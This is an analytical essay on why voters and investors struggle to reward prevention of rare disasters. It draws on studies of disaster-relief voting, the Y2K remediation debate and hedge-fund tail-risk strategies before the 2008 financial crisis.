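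More recent studies also find that voters reward disaster declarations, but they cast doubt on the other earlier findings. *Make it Burn* (2024) combined frequent surveys of presidential approval with records of wildfires. Obama gained support where he approved federal aid and lost none where he refused it. The gain was temporary and came entirely from independents. *Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences* (Choi, Noy and Sedai, 2025) examined county votes from 1996 to 2020. It found that severe disasters reduced the vote for the president's party and that declarations recovered a substantial part of the loss, especially in urban areas politically aligned with the president. It also found that partisan alignment explained voters' responses more consistently than declarations did.

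All these studies concern what presidents did after a disaster. Voters could judge every disaster declaration fairly and still not notice whether anyone had maintained the levees, so the evidence that voters are attentive does not contradict the finding about preparedness. It does make that finding harder to attribute to general ignorance, because people who know that the president turned down their governor's request are following the news quite closely.

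### Sixty-nine per cent for prevention

For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% said the government should put spending on prevention first, and 20% chose relief. Majorities chose prevention even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government. The three noted that researchers had previously inferred from election results, without asking people, that voters do not want prevention.

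The researchers checked whether people meant their stated preference for prevention. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked what came to mind about spending on disasters, and 30% of respondents brought up prevention, nearly as many as the 33% who brought up relief. Later they gave people nine reasons to put prevention first and ten to put relief first, in varying order. Hearing the opposing case lowered support for each by a similar, modest amount, and prevention stayed well ahead.

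They also described a governor running for re-election who had either raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for more prevention or relief, or declined to. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's standing 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief. This is almost the reverse of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections.

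People may support spending in a survey but vote against it, so Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to preventing natural disasters. They found 12 between 1990 and 2022, 11 of which legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved 82% of those 11, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general election ballots. With only 11 cases, that difference amounts to less than one measure. But voters in several states did agree to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on dams and flood control.

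In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, which Bechtel and Mannino took as a sign that the public leans towards relief. Gilens and colleagues interpret the same figure as strong support for prevention. Their interpretation is more convincing, because preparedness received only about 6% of federal spending on the two between 1985 and 2004, and matching the median respondent's split would have meant raising that share about eightfold.

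Bechtel and Mannino found that neither people's own accounts of what had happened to them in disasters nor records of damage and injuries in their counties predicted how they divided the money. Information did affect the division. One randomly chosen group read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave preparedness about $50 million, compared with $44 million among people who had not read this. Republicans and Democrats responded about equally to the information.

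In another experiment, they described a dam that would reduce the damage from a future flood by $20 million, and varied its price. Cutting the price from $14 million to $2 million raised average support only from about 63 to 68 on a scale with a maximum of 100. Anyone weighing costs against benefits should have responded far more strongly. People seem to like prevention in general, without much sense of which projects are worthwhile. That may be enough to pass a ballot measure, but it gives an incumbent little reason to choose the right projects.

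### Why the surveys and the elections disagree

Part of the explanation is that survey respondents have information that real voters lack. In the experiment with the governor, the researchers told every respondent whether the governor had increased spending on prevention. A real voter would have to find out, and politicians may not tell her. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, which would give them little reason to advertise their work on prevention. The researchers also defined prevention in the survey as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", so respondents, unlike voters looking at an actual levee, could assume the money would work.

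The election study is also limited to detecting differences between counties, because Healy and Malhotra allowed for the national swing in each election. Someone in Kansas who wants the country to prepare for disasters has no particular reason to reward the president more for a levee in Kansas than for one in Louisiana. If voters everywhere rewarded a president for national preparedness, this method would miss it. That seems unlikely, though, since preparedness spending came to less than a dollar per person each year and few people can have known about it.

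Also, voters in an election judge prevention together with everything else a government does, but a ballot measure lets them vote on prevention alone. In 2006 Californians passed Proposition 1E, which offered $4.1 billion for flood control, with 64% of the vote. In Los Angeles County 67% voted for it, although most of the money would be spent elsewhere. Gilens and colleagues point out that the last poll, which put support at about 60%, predicted the result fairly well. Healy and Malhotra note that experts had been warning about California's levees before Hurricane Katrina but large-scale action came only afterwards, and that supporters of the measure mentioned the hurricane in their argument to voters.

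This kind of attention can fade long before the work is finished. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began to improve the city's levees and planned to finish by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real drop was probably smaller, but concern had clearly weakened.

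### Why voters might suspect an honest government

Sean Gailmard and John Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) offers another explanation, which does not require voters to be forgetful or foolish. The voter in their model can see the spending on prevention, unlike voters in some other theorists' work, but has reason to mistrust it. She wants the government to prevent disasters when prevention is worth the money, but only the incumbent knows when that is. She also does not know whether he is honest, and a corrupt politician may profit from the spending, perhaps because his friends get the contracts.

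A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can stop useful projects. Suppose 70% of politicians are honest and 30% are corrupt, and that a proposed flood barrier has a 30% chance of being worth building.

- Imagine first that honest incumbents ignore the election and build only when the barrier is worthwhile. Corrupt incumbents always build, because they take a cut.
- An honest incumbent then builds in 21% of all cases (0.7 × 0.3) and a corrupt one in 30%. When the voter sees a barrier going up, the chance that the incumbent is honest is 21 / 51, or 41%.
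- An untried challenger has a 70% chance of being honest, so she votes the builder out. If the incumbent does not build, she knows he is honest and re-elects him.
- Honest incumbents can work this out. If they care more about staying in office than about the barrier, they stop building even when the city needs it.
- Now only corrupt incumbents build, so the voter's suspicion is entirely correct.

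The voter knows that an honest incumbent neglects a worthwhile barrier 30% of the time. She re-elects him anyway because the challenger may be corrupt, and because an honest politician in his last term, with no election to fear, would build what the city needs. She would do better if she could commit in advance to punishing neglect, but on election day she faces the conflict Fearon described between sanctioning (punishing past neglect) and selection (choosing the better politician).

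In this version, even a flood would not change the voter's choice. She might learn from it that the city had needed the barrier, but she already knew that an honest incumbent would have refused to build it. She can see the harm and trace it to a decision, yet she has good reason to keep the person who made it. Relief does not have this problem because everyone can see that the victims need help. Honest and corrupt politicians both send it, so sending it does not make anyone look dishonest.

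The evidence for this in practice is mixed. The model implies that presidents should lose votes by spending on preparedness, but Healy and Malhotra found an effect close to zero. When Gilens and colleagues gave respondents reasons to prefer relief, the risk of corruption persuaded fewer people than several other reasons did. That counts against suspicion as the main explanation, although someone who approves of prevention in general might still suspect corruption in a particular contract.

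One small programme suggests that governments can make prevention both visible and trusted. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in deciding what to do. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

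### Deaths, relief and preparation in the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020 American voters could have judged their president on the harm the virus did, the relief he sent or how well the country had prepared. A county-level study by Baccini and colleagues found that Trump lost votes where there were more cases, which suggests that the harm affected how people voted. The effect of relief is harder to measure. Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 for most adults that spring, and Trump's name appeared on the cheques, but the money went to every county at once, so comparing counties cannot show how many votes it won him.

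There is little sign that preparation before 2020 affected the vote, and voters would have had trouble deciding whom to punish. The government gave out most of the national stockpile's protective masks during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and neither the Obama nor the Trump administration properly replaced them. Trump's opponent, Joe Biden, had been vice-president for most of that time. In 2021, Gilens and colleagues found that most people, including most Trump voters, thought the government should have spent more on preparing for a pandemic like COVID-19. When they repeated their main questions in 2023, support for spending more on disaster prevention in general had fallen by 6.6 points, about twice as much as support for spending more on relief.

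## The Year 2000 computer problem

Disaster preparedness wins presidents few votes, perhaps partly because few people notice it. The work on the Year 2000 computer problem was hard to miss. In the late 1990s experts warned that computers across the world would fail on 1 January 2000, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent it. Very little went wrong, and people still disagree about whether the work averted a disaster or none was coming.

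### Two missing digits

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, with 1998 as 98. Most of them expected their programs to be scrapped long before the century ended, but many were still running in the 1990s. Such a program stores both 1900 and 2000 as 00. To find the age of someone born in 1935, it subtracts 35 from the last two digits of the current year, which gives 64 in 1999 and minus 35 in 2000. An error like that could make a pension system stop or send wrong figures to other systems.

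People also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment, because some track the date. If enough failed at midnight, power cuts might bring down telephone networks and banks. In January 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a forecast that half of Japan's companies and 15% of American ones would suffer a "mission-critical" failure from the Y2K (Year 2000) bug.

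The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion on the problem. John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, estimated that the rest of the world spent another $100 billion, according to Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999). Other estimates of the world total went as high as $500 billion, since there was no agreed way to count. The US federal government's share was about $8.5 billion, enough to pay for more than 40 years of disaster preparedness at the average annual spending from 1985 to 2004.

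This is the opposite of the neglect usually expected from the electoral incentive. The fixed date probably explains much of the difference, since any failure would come ten months before a presidential election and everyone would know who had been in charge.

### What failed

Joel Willemssen of the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, described the results to a House hearing four weeks after the date. As Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, reported, the more serious failures included these:

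- The Defense Department could not process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems, and took until 3 January to restore it fully.
- Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at eight airport sites, for up to 2 hours and 12 minutes. There was no backup, so this could have affected flights in severe weather.
- More than 7,000 small merchants charged customers twice, producing over 470,000 duplicate card transactions.
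- A bank's software fault delayed at least $50 million in Medicare payments to hospitals and nursing facilities by a day.

Other countries had similar trouble. A court computer in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. In Kazakhstan, staff at a power station that could not afford new systems controlled 250 devices per power unit by hand. No country reported a serious breakdown of an essential service.

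Official reviews credited the repairs with preventing serious failures. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) called the spending necessary, and the UK government concluded that the work and money had been worthwhile. But the bodies that wrote these reviews had run the repair programmes or pressed for them. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its official account of the results was 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits.

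### The case of Italy

The Australian economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the danger before the date, argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems, yet it had little more trouble than the United States. Many small businesses and schools did nothing and also had few problems. Quiggin thought most organizations should have waited for programs to break and then repaired them, an approach called "fix on failure". He would still have repaired in advance the few systems that could not be allowed to stop.

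Defenders of the repairs answer that Italy also benefited from them, because it used much of the same software as other countries and multinational companies repaired their systems abroad as well as at home. Motorola's $225 million budget paid for overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

Late starters could also use what others had learned. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored to coordinate national programmes, reported that repairing business software had cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. The price later fell to a few cents as automatic tools improved. Early testers had also found that embedded chips posed a serious risk in only a few places, so latecomers didn't have to search everywhere.

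Quiggin replied that if copying was so cheap, Australia should have copied too. This is a good argument for one country to wait, but not for every country to wait, because somebody had to build the tools and test the power stations first.

Another defence is that Italy, Russia and poorer countries depended less on computers. This explains little about Italy, where computers were widespread. It also doesn't explain why the Cooperation Center's spending index, which already adjusts for the number of automated systems in a country, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center attributed the gap partly to lower costs for countries that started late and partly to costs being less visible in some countries.

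Sweden also counts against Quiggin's claim that only English-speaking countries mounted a large, systematic response, which he attributed partly to their companies' fear of lawsuits. Sweden had the highest figure on the index, and some analysts cited by the Senate committee believed that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States.

### Faults that people found early

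In surveys taken before 1 January 2000, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public had heard about. These glitches show that the bug was real. Quiggin instead concluded that companies could fix such faults without anyone noticing, which is how fix on failure is supposed to work.

Quiggin also argued that 1999 had been a rehearsal, because many organizations began their 2000 financial year then. The consulting firm Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero, even without further repairs. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because even if the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none. A clean year therefore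 can't rule out five or six failures in 2000. The 1999 results also came too late to be grounds for condemning most of the earlier repairs, which had been under way for years.

The small merchants are a better test. The vendor of the card-processing system they all used said it had told users in February 1999 that they would need an upgrade. Merchants who did not upgrade double-charged their customers, so the fault was real and the upgrade prevented it. But more than 5,800 of the 7,000 had fixed their systems by 19 January, and the card companies soon reversed nearly all the duplicate charges. For a shop, waiting to fix the system until it failed meant a few weeks of nuisance.

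Embedded chips are the sceptics' strongest case. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, testing had lowered the projection to 0.001%. The fear of blackouts rested largely on these chips, so it seems to have been mostly a false alarm.

Some failures certainly went unreported, since companies and governments had no reason to publicize them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had found incidents in many of them. But a power cut is much harder for a country to hide than a payroll error.

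Large organizations probably needed to repair their financial and administrative software, but much of the search for faults in lifts, office equipment and small firms was probably unnecessary. Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion was spent on each. Some of it bought new computers that organizations would have needed soon anyway.

### Why success looks like a false alarm

Little would go wrong at the date change whether the repairs had worked or the alarm had been false, so the verdict on the repairs depends on what would have happened without them.

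Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real, and that repairs would prevent it 95% of the time. After a quiet night in a country that made the repairs, the chance that the danger was real falls only to 49% (0.475 / 0.975). It falls to 9% in a country that did nothing, if a real danger would have left only a 10% chance of a quiet night there. If that country did in fact get late and borrowed repairs, with a 60% chance of working, it falls to 38%. The argument about Italy therefore depends mostly on how much repair Italy really got.

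Officials had good reason to repair too much. Quiggin pointed out that anyone who argued for waiting would be blamed if a system failed but would gain little if it didn't, while anyone who argued for a complete repair was safe, because they could credit the repair when nothing failed. He found no lawsuits or inquiries afterwards over wasted money.

### A model of the incumbent's choice

Fishman and Klunover modelled this problem in *To Act or not to Act?* (2020). An incumbent must decide whether to pay for measures that would certainly prevent a possible disaster. A competent incumbent knows the true chance of disaster, *p*′. An incompetent one knows only the average chance, *p*, and voters cannot tell which type they have. Both types care only about re-election. A quiet term without the measures is worth 1 to voters, a disaster is worth 0, and the measures cost *p*, so voters want action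 only when the danger is above average.

If the incumbent does nothing, voters always find out whether the danger was real, because the disaster either happens or doesn't. If she acts, there is a chance, *y*, that they never find out. For example, a floodgate may hold back all the water, so that nobody can tell whether there would have been a flood, or it may let a harmless amount through, which shows that it prevented one.

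Fishman and Klunover first consider backward-looking voters, who ask only whether the policy now seems to have been right. If the incumbent does nothing, she survives when there is no disaster, with probability 1 − *p*′. If she acts, she survives when the truth stays hidden or when the danger proves real, with probability *y* + (1 − *y*)*p*′. Voters give her the benefit of the doubt in the hidden case because competent incumbents act only when the danger is high enough. She therefore does better by acting whenever

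*p*′ > (1 − *y*) / (2 − *y*).

| Chance that the truth stays hidden after she acts | She acts when the danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the average danger is 20%, voters want the incumbent to act when the danger is above 20%. An incumbent acts too rarely when voters will probably learn whether a success was a real rescue or a false alarm (the first two rows), and too often when they will be unable to tell. The last rows resemble the incentive that Quiggin described.

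Forward-looking voters make this worse because they also judge an incumbent's competence by her decision. An incompetent incumbent knows only the average danger, so she makes the same choice whatever the true danger is. If competent incumbents sometimes chose differently, voters would take the incompetent one's choice as a sign of incompetence and remove anyone who made it, so no incumbent would dare to make it. The only stable outcomes are that every incumbent acts or that none does, and in both cases the competent incumbent's knowledge goes unused.

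Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, and *y* is 80%. With backward-looking voters, a competent incumbent acts only when the danger is 35%, and the voter gets 0.875 on average. With forward-looking voters, she ignores what she knows, and the voter gets 0.8. Judging by results works better here than a more sophisticated rule, which gives some support to the results-based defence.

But the size of the disaster again makes no difference to the incumbent. Fishman and Klunover show that backward-looking voters get the same policy even when they want more protection than in the basic model. If voters always learned the truth, an incumbent would ignore a 40% chance of catastrophe, because she would still have a 60% chance of keeping her job.

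### Outcome bias

Even voters who know everything the government knew may judge it unfairly. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments on outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision worse after a bad result. In one case a surgeon operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants had all the information the surgeon had, but they rated the decision worse, on a seven-point scale from clearly correct to inexcusable, when the patient died. Participants generally said, when asked, that outcomes should not count.

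In 2023 Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and found the same bias, even among people who said that outcomes should not matter. In ordinary politics some judgment by outcomes would be reasonable, since a disaster can reveal incompetence, but the experiments ruled out that justification.

Baron and Hershey also found that people judging gambles thought better of a choice when the rejected option turned out badly. This may explain why the repairs earned so little admiration when 2000 began quietly. The rejected option was to wait, and that seemed to have turned out well in Italy. The Senate committee defended the spending based on what people could have known at the time, saying that the evidence from 1998 and early 1999 had made the risks of doing less look too serious to accept.

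### Records that could settle the dispute

A log of defects would help if it recorded what each defect would have done, how soon someone would have noticed it, and how long the repair took. The survey figure of 70% does not include this information, since it counts a misprinted date the same as a failed payroll.

Software also allows a test that is impossible with a levee. An agency can keep a copy of the unrepaired program, run it on an isolated computer with the clock set forward, and see what breaks. Doing this for a random sample of systems would give a fair estimate of what the repairs prevented. The agency could also leave some unimportant systems unrepaired, as the merchants did by accident.

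Forecasts recorded in advance help judge between two sides only where their expectations differ. By late 1999 both officials and sceptics expected a fairly quiet night in the United States, so the quiet there favoured neither. They disagreed about Italy. That November a British body called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year, and the sceptics were right that there was no need. Gartner expected problems to peak in mid-2000, with some lasting until 2003, but governments wound up their programmes within months. The Cooperation Center was more accurate, predicting from September 1999 that there would be few serious disruptions, if any.

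Few people had much reason to collect such records once the danger had passed. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the Cooperation Center was due to close the next day. Five years later, Quiggin could find no serious evaluation of whether the repairs had been worth the money.

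## Investment returns before the 2008 financial crisis

A fund manager can earn excellent returns from an investment that will eventually ruin his clients. Until it does, his record makes his decisions look better than they are, whereas the people who repaired computers before 2000 had only an uneventful New Year's Eve to show for their work. Much of the financial system had a record like the manager's before 2008, and leading regulators cited it as evidence that the system had become safer.

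### Selling insurance against a rare loss

A manager with no talent for choosing investments can still produce steady returns by selling insurance. He might promise to pay if the stock market crashes, or if a large company defaults on its debts. The buyers pay him a premium, and in most years he keeps it.

A hypothetical manager runs a $100 million fund in a market with a 10% chance of crashing each year. He sells promises that each pay one dollar after a crash, at the fair price of ten cents. Selling 111 million of them brings in $11.1 million, so the fund holds $111.1 million, just enough to pay every buyer. He reports an 11% return in the nine years out of ten without a crash and pays out the whole fund in the other.

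If a hundred managers did this, each insuring against a different event, about 59 would still have a clean record after five years (0.9⁵ = 0.59). Each of the 59 would have made 69% for clients without a losing year, while the other 41 would have lost everything. Averaged over all hundred managers, the strategy earns nothing, but nobody could learn that from a survivor's results.

### Copying a skilled manager

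Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds, often tell clients what they gained or lost but not how. Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, proved that under these conditions a manager with no skill can copy the record of any skilled manager for a time, without knowing her methods. He proceeds as follows:

- He picks a record to copy, such as ten years of returns 10% above what government bonds pay.
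- He puts his clients' money in government bonds.
- Each year he sells just enough insurance for the premiums to lift the fund by 10%. At fair prices this carries a 9% chance of ruin (1 − 1/1.1).
- If he escapes ruin, his return for the year matches hers exactly, and he does the same again the next year.

His chance of lasting all ten years is 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%. More generally, if the skilled manager has multiplied her clients' money by *M* relative to an ordinary investment, he can match her with a probability of at least 1/*M*, however many years she took. If she doubled their money on that measure, he has at least an even chance of matching her.

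A long record is some evidence of skill, but less than it seems. If 10 managers in 100 are skilled and the other 90 copy them, all 10 skilled managers and about 35 of the copiers will still be in business after ten years. These survivors all have perfect records, so a client who picks one at random has a 22% chance of getting a skilled manager.

Copying also pays well. Most hedge funds charge a yearly fee of 1–2% and usually take 20% of the profits above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculated that the skilled manager of a $100 million fund with a 2% fee would earn over $80 million in ten years. The copier would earn over $40 million on average, even allowing for the times he is ruined. They added that clients lose just as much if the copier sincerely believes he can beat the market.

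The proof assumes that the manager can sell insurance at a fair price, that clients see only returns, and that he cares only about his average income. The last assumption looks doubtful, since most people would dislike a 61% chance of ruin within ten years. Foster and Young replied that he could run several funds that insure against unrelated events, so that some would probably survive. But investments that seem unrelated in normal times can fail together in a crisis.

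### Bonuses, penalties and disclosure

*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), the published version of the work, concluded that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Some contracts pay a bonus only when a fund passes its previous peak, but this doesn't stop the copier, whose fund reaches a new peak every year until it collapses. Making him invest his own money doesn't deter him either, because on average the strategy doesn't reduce the value of his share.

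In January 2008 the economist Raghuram Rajan proposed holding back bonuses until investors could be reasonably sure that the profits were real. Young (2008), in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, answered that the wait would be too long. A manager who runs a 5% yearly risk of ruin has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years, after which he collects his share of a decade of false profits. The 2008 draft of *The Hedge Fund Game* gives $43.3 million as the average delayed bonus for the copier whose fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving. This seems to be a mistake, since he gets that much only if the fund survives, so the average is about $16.7 million. That is still a large reward for no skill, and he also collects yearly fees.

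Any penalty large enough to keep out copiers also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose a manager must deposit $10 million, which clients keep if the fund collapses, and the record being copied doubles clients' money. A skilled manager could have doubled her $10 million by investing it herself, so she accepts only if her fees will exceed $10 million. The copier has an even chance of collecting the fees or losing the deposit, so he also accepts only if the fees exceed $10 million.

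Some real contracts do make managers share losses. *Price of liquidity in the reinsurance of fund returns* (2020) describes "first-loss" schemes, in which a manager might cover losses of up to 10% of the initial investment and take 50% of the profits instead of 20%. In the $100 million fund with a 10% yearly chance of ruin, the manager would then gain $5.6 million in a good year and lose $10 million in a bad one, an average gain of about $4 million a year. The ordinary 20% bonus would bring in only about $2 million, so the larger share of the profits more than makes up for the penalty.

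Disclosure works better because it lets a client see, before any crash, that the fund would owe $111 million if one happened. Foster and Young recommended that skilled managers reveal more about their strategies and risks to distinguish themselves from copiers. But a copier needs to sell insurance only once per reporting period, and that insurance can expire within a day, so a list of the fund's holdings at the end of each quarter could miss it. An inspector would also need to see the fund's trades.

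### A warning at Jackson Hole

Rajan (2005), then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, described the danger of hidden tail risk in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* He argued that bankers in the 1950s and 1960s had earned mostly fixed salaries and gained little from taking risks, but that modern investment managers shared in their clients' gains much more than in their losses. New clients also rushed to funds that had done well, while existing clients were slow to leave funds that had done badly.

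Judging a manager properly takes many years of returns, but managers' pay depended on much shorter periods. This gave them reason to take risks that paid steadily and rarely went wrong. Some insurance companies and pension funds were already selling guarantees against corporate default. Managers also copied each other's investments, since clients tend to forgive a loss that everyone else has suffered. This copying made it more likely that many funds would fail at once.

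Rajan gave the example of hedge funds that traded bonds. In their worst month between 1990 and 1997, they lost an average of 2.58%. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, they lost more than 6% in both September and October. He thought modern finance had made the world better off overall, but that it might also have raised the probability, though still small, of "a catastrophic meltdown".

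He presented the paper in August 2005 at a conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, honouring Alan Greenspan, who had led the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, for 18 years. Former Treasury secretary Larry Summers called the paper's premise "slightly Luddite" and "largely misguided", according to the record published by the organizer, the Kansas City Fed (2005).

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied in more detail in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005). He observed that output and inflation in industrial countries had varied much less over the previous 20 years. Between 2001 and 2003, share prices had fallen unusually far and defaults had risen, but lenders had kept lending. Option prices suggested that investors expected the calm to continue. Kohn also saw no need for governments to regulate fund managers' pay, because their employers had reputations to protect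 and would discourage reckless risks themselves.

Twenty calm years were weak evidence that a severe crisis was unlikely. If the yearly chance of one was 1%, there was an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one. If it was 3%, the chance was still 54%. Option prices were even weaker evidence, because people who sell insurance against a crash push its price down, so the insurance would be cheap if Rajan was right. The shocks of 2001–03 were a better test, but mainly of how the system coped with falling share prices, whereas the 2008 crisis grew out of mortgage losses at banks that had borrowed heavily.

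A good record can also make people less careful. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, modelled a decision-maker who sensibly lowers his estimate of a danger after each quiet period and then spends less on precautions. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after 24 successful shuttle flights. Those successes did little to narrow the earlier estimates of the risk of disaster, which had ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight.

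Rajan had spoken of a small probability, so neither the two further quiet years nor the crisis alone could prove whether he was right. How the losses arose is better evidence. The insurer AIG had sold guarantees on mortgage investments, much like the guarantees he described, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to lend it up to $85 billion to keep it from collapsing.

### How voters judged the boom and the crash

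During the boom, regulators and governments got credit for the same steady results. The Kansas City Fed's *Foreword* (2005) to the conference papers noted that the American economy had grown steadily with low inflation, apart from two mild recessions. Presidents of both parties had reappointed Greenspan, who never had to face voters. Irish voters re-elected the governing party, Fianna Fáil, in May 2007 after years of growth that had come to depend heavily on property lending. Such lending brings in jobs and tax revenue before any losses appear, just as a seller of insurance collects premiums before paying claims.

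After the crash, voters turned against the parties in office. In the United States, the Republicans lost the presidency seven weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the Democrats lost the House of Representatives two years later. The vote share of Ireland's governing party, Fianna Fáil, fell from 42% in 2007 to 17% in 2011.

In *Ideology and Retrospection in Electoral Responses to the Great Recession* (2014), Larry Bartels, co-author of the shark study, compared elections in wealthy democracies. He found that voters punished left-wing and right-wing governments alike for poor growth, and made little allowance for the state of the world economy. In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 countries since 1870. They found that after financial crises, governing majorities shrank and far-right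 parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average. Ordinary recessions did not have the same effect.

This was a much stronger response than the influenza of 1918 produced, and governments everywhere could see that a banking crisis might remove them from office. But it worked poorly as a way of choosing better rulers. Spain's property boom began under the conservative People's Party, but the Socialists were in office when it collapsed, and in 2011 voters gave the People's Party an absolute majority. In Iceland, the two parties that had privatized the banks returned to government together in 2013. They won partly by promising to relieve household debts, so voters may simply have preferred their plans. Summers, who had dismissed Rajan's warning, became President Obama's chief White House economic adviser in 2009.

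### Officials who work for a quiet term

Officials can neglect a danger even if they are hard-working and have nothing to gain from risky lending. In *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, Fox and Van Weelden (2015) modelled an official who wants to keep his job. Voters can't see his ability or what he does, so they judge his ability by results. They would want him to prevent a catastrophic crisis, but if such a crisis is rare enough, he concentrates on work that benefits them when no crisis comes.

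A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of rarity. An official can put extra effort into either public services or prevention, and voters re-elect him if the result is good. Extra effort on services raises the chance of a good result by 20 percentage points if there is no crisis, while extra effort on prevention raises it by 80 points if there is one. In the table, rarer crises are more harmful, so that the average benefit of prevention to voters stays the same. The unit of harm is the value of a good result from public services.

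| Chance of a crisis in the term | Harm if unprepared | Average harm prevented | Re-election gain from prevention | Re-election gain from services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 8 | 16 points | 16 points |
| 5% | 200 | 8 | 4 points | 19 points |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8 points | 19.8 points |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08 points | 19.98 points |

When the chance of a crisis is below 20%, the official does better by neglecting prevention. At 1%, voters benefit about 40 times as much from prevention as from work on services, but work on services helps his re-election about 25 times as much as prevention does. His reward for preventing a crisis falls tenfold each time the crisis becomes ten times rarer.

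Making office more valuable could help with a single precaution, but it doesn't help here, because this official is choosing between two ways of keeping office. The more he values office, the keener he is to choose the one that wins more votes. Voters would have to see the preparations themselves, and even then they might suspect corruption, as in Gailmard and Patty's model.

An official may also have reason to hide a danger he knows about. In a separate model, Benoît and Dubra assume that officials receive private information about whether a risk is high or low, but that only competent officials receive correct information. Voters compare what the official announced with what then happened. If even a high risk means only a 10% chance of disaster during his term, an official who announces it will probably see no disaster and look less competent. He therefore announces a low risk whatever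 his information, and prepares only for a low risk.

Benoît and Dubra apply this to New Orleans, where the historical chance of a hurricane of the strongest class was 2.4% in four years and 4.7% in eight. A politician could therefore neglect the levees with little risk to their career, even though this was a bad bet for the city. If voters promised to re-elect officials regardless, officials would no longer be tempted to hide bad news, but they would also have no electoral reason to find out about the danger.

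### How elections differ from investment funds

A government that allows a risky boom is much like the manager who sells insurance, because it enjoys the growth now and the crash will probably come under someone else. But voters have some advantages over investors. A government can't adjust its risks to match a chosen record as precisely as a trader can, and it usually has more trouble hiding them. Opposition parties, auditors and journalists can examine laws and budgets, and a legislature can demand information that a hedge fund would refuse to give its clients. Foster and Young's proof applies only to people who judge by returns alone, so it doesn't rule out that voters with this other evidence can judge well.

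In other ways, voters are worse off than investors. An investor can divide her savings among 20 managers and lose only a twentieth when one fails. A country has only one government at a time, and when that government fails, the people who voted against it are ruined too.

Investors can sometimes recover part of what they lost, or at least reclaim what they paid the manager. After the crisis, British regulators required banks whose staff take large risks to hold back part of those employees' bonuses for three to seven years, and allowed the banks to reclaim bonuses for seven to ten years. A rare disaster can take longer than ten years to occur, but lawyers can also pursue the banks. In 2014 Bank of America agreed to pay $16.65 billion to settle American government claims, mostly over mortgage investments.

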